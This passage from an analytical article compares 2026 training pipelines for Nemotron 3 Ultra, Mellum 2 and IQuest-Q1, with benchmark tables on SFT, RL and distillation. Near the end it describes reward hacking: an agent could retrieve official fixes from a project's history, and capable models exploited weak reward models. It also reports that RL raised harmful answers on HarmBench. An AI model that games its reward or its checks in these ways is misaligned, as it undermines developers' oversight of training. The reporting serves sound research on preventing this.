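| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | SFT, RL, brief SFT, then two rounds of distillation |
| Mellum 2 | 12 billion (2.5 billion) | SFT, RL |
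| IQuest-Q1 | 320 billion (15 billion) | SFT, RL in separate subjects, distillation |

Three recipes from 2026 resemble the first half of unified training, in which the model trains on demonstrations alongside general text. NVIDIA put SFT-style examples in code, science and general subjects into its model's pretraining data (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). JetBrains did something similar in the second of three pretraining phases (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, 2026). IQuest Research added a stage between pretraining and SFT that mixed ordinary text with question-and-answer pairs and recordings of agents completing tasks (*IQuest-Q1*, 2026).

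The SFT stages are large. NVIDIA's settings imply about 70 billion tokens of SFT, or 0.35 per cent of the 20 trillion used in pretraining. JetBrains made three passes through its data, processing 47 billion tokens for a version that answers directly and 167 billion for a version that reasons first.

### SFT again, after RL

NVIDIA ran RL on many subjects at once, including code, mathematics, safety and tool use. It found that as the number of subjects grew, each made up only a small part of a batch, and balancing them became harder. It therefore trained more than ten specialised teachers and combined them into one student through on-policy distillation, with each teacher scoring the student's answers in its own subject.

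The table gives scores in per cent after each stage. The last column is the best specialised teacher for the task.

| Benchmark | SFT | RL | Distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
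| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

NVIDIA added a very short SFT stage on the teachers' data between RL and distillation. Some teachers had been trained on different demonstrations, so the student's answers were unlike the ones they had learned from, and their scores were less useful. Distillation raised the BrowseComp score from 31.0 to 44.4 per cent with this warm-up, and to 33.0 per cent without it. NVIDIA reports that the warm-up did little damage to other skills and that distillation then repaired that damage. SFT after RL greatly lowered accuracy in the SRFT experiments, so keeping the stage short and following it with distillation probably matters.

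The warm-up hardly helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where distillation closed only 17 per cent of the gap to the teacher. The teacher had been through another SFT stage of 40 billion tokens, and NVIDIA suggests that it had learned lines of reasoning the student almost never writes. A teacher that only scores the student's own answers is unlikely to pass these on, whereas demonstrations can do so at any stage of training.

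Two parts of this recipe also help preserve older skills. In subjects without a specialised teacher, the model from the RL stage served as its own teacher, so the distillation loss worked like a KL penalty towards that earlier model. The 40-billion-token SFT stage included 7.5 per cent general data to preserve instruction following. IQuest Research merged the weights of specialised models and of checkpoints from different stages, which is similar to the averaging that Lin and colleagues had used to reduce the alignment tax.

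NVIDIA did not compare its pipeline with joint training and says it lacked the time and resources to test some other arrangements systematically. The scores show that the sequence works at this scale, but not whether another arrangement would work better.

NVIDIA relied on fixing the task and the scorer to prevent reward hacking. An agent learning to fix software could have found the official solution in the project's history, so the engineers deleted all later versions of the code and blocked the commands that could download them. For conversation, they trained a larger reward model after seeing that more capable models exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models more often.

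### What RL removed from Mellum 2

JetBrains used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, and the loss it gives contains no supervised term. Kojic and colleagues report scores for the direct-answer version before and after RL:

| Benchmark | After SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 30.9 | 37.2 |
| Tool use over several turns | 43.1 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 29.9 | 41.7 |
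| IFEval | 69.3 | 75.8 |
| Notices false premises | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Harmful answers on HarmBench (lower is better) | 8.4 | 23.1 |

RL improved most abilities but almost tripled the rate of harmful answers. The SFT data included examples of safe responses, while the RL prompts covered code, mathematics, tool use, instruction following, reasoning and general knowledge. The model also became slightly more willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, which suggests a general shift towards compliance.

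An early RL run weakened another behavior learned in SFT. The model was supposed to answer directly, but it began to reason aloud, using words such as "wait" or "hmm" an average of 7.3 times per mathematics answer. JetBrains reduced the average to 0.6 by lowering the reward for correct answers that contained these words.

Both changes are the kind that advocates of joint training warn about, and they occurred in a released model rather than a small experiment. JetBrains fixed the second by changing the reward, without adding demonstrations to RL. Including safety prompts in the RL stage, as NVIDIA did, might likewise have limited the first.
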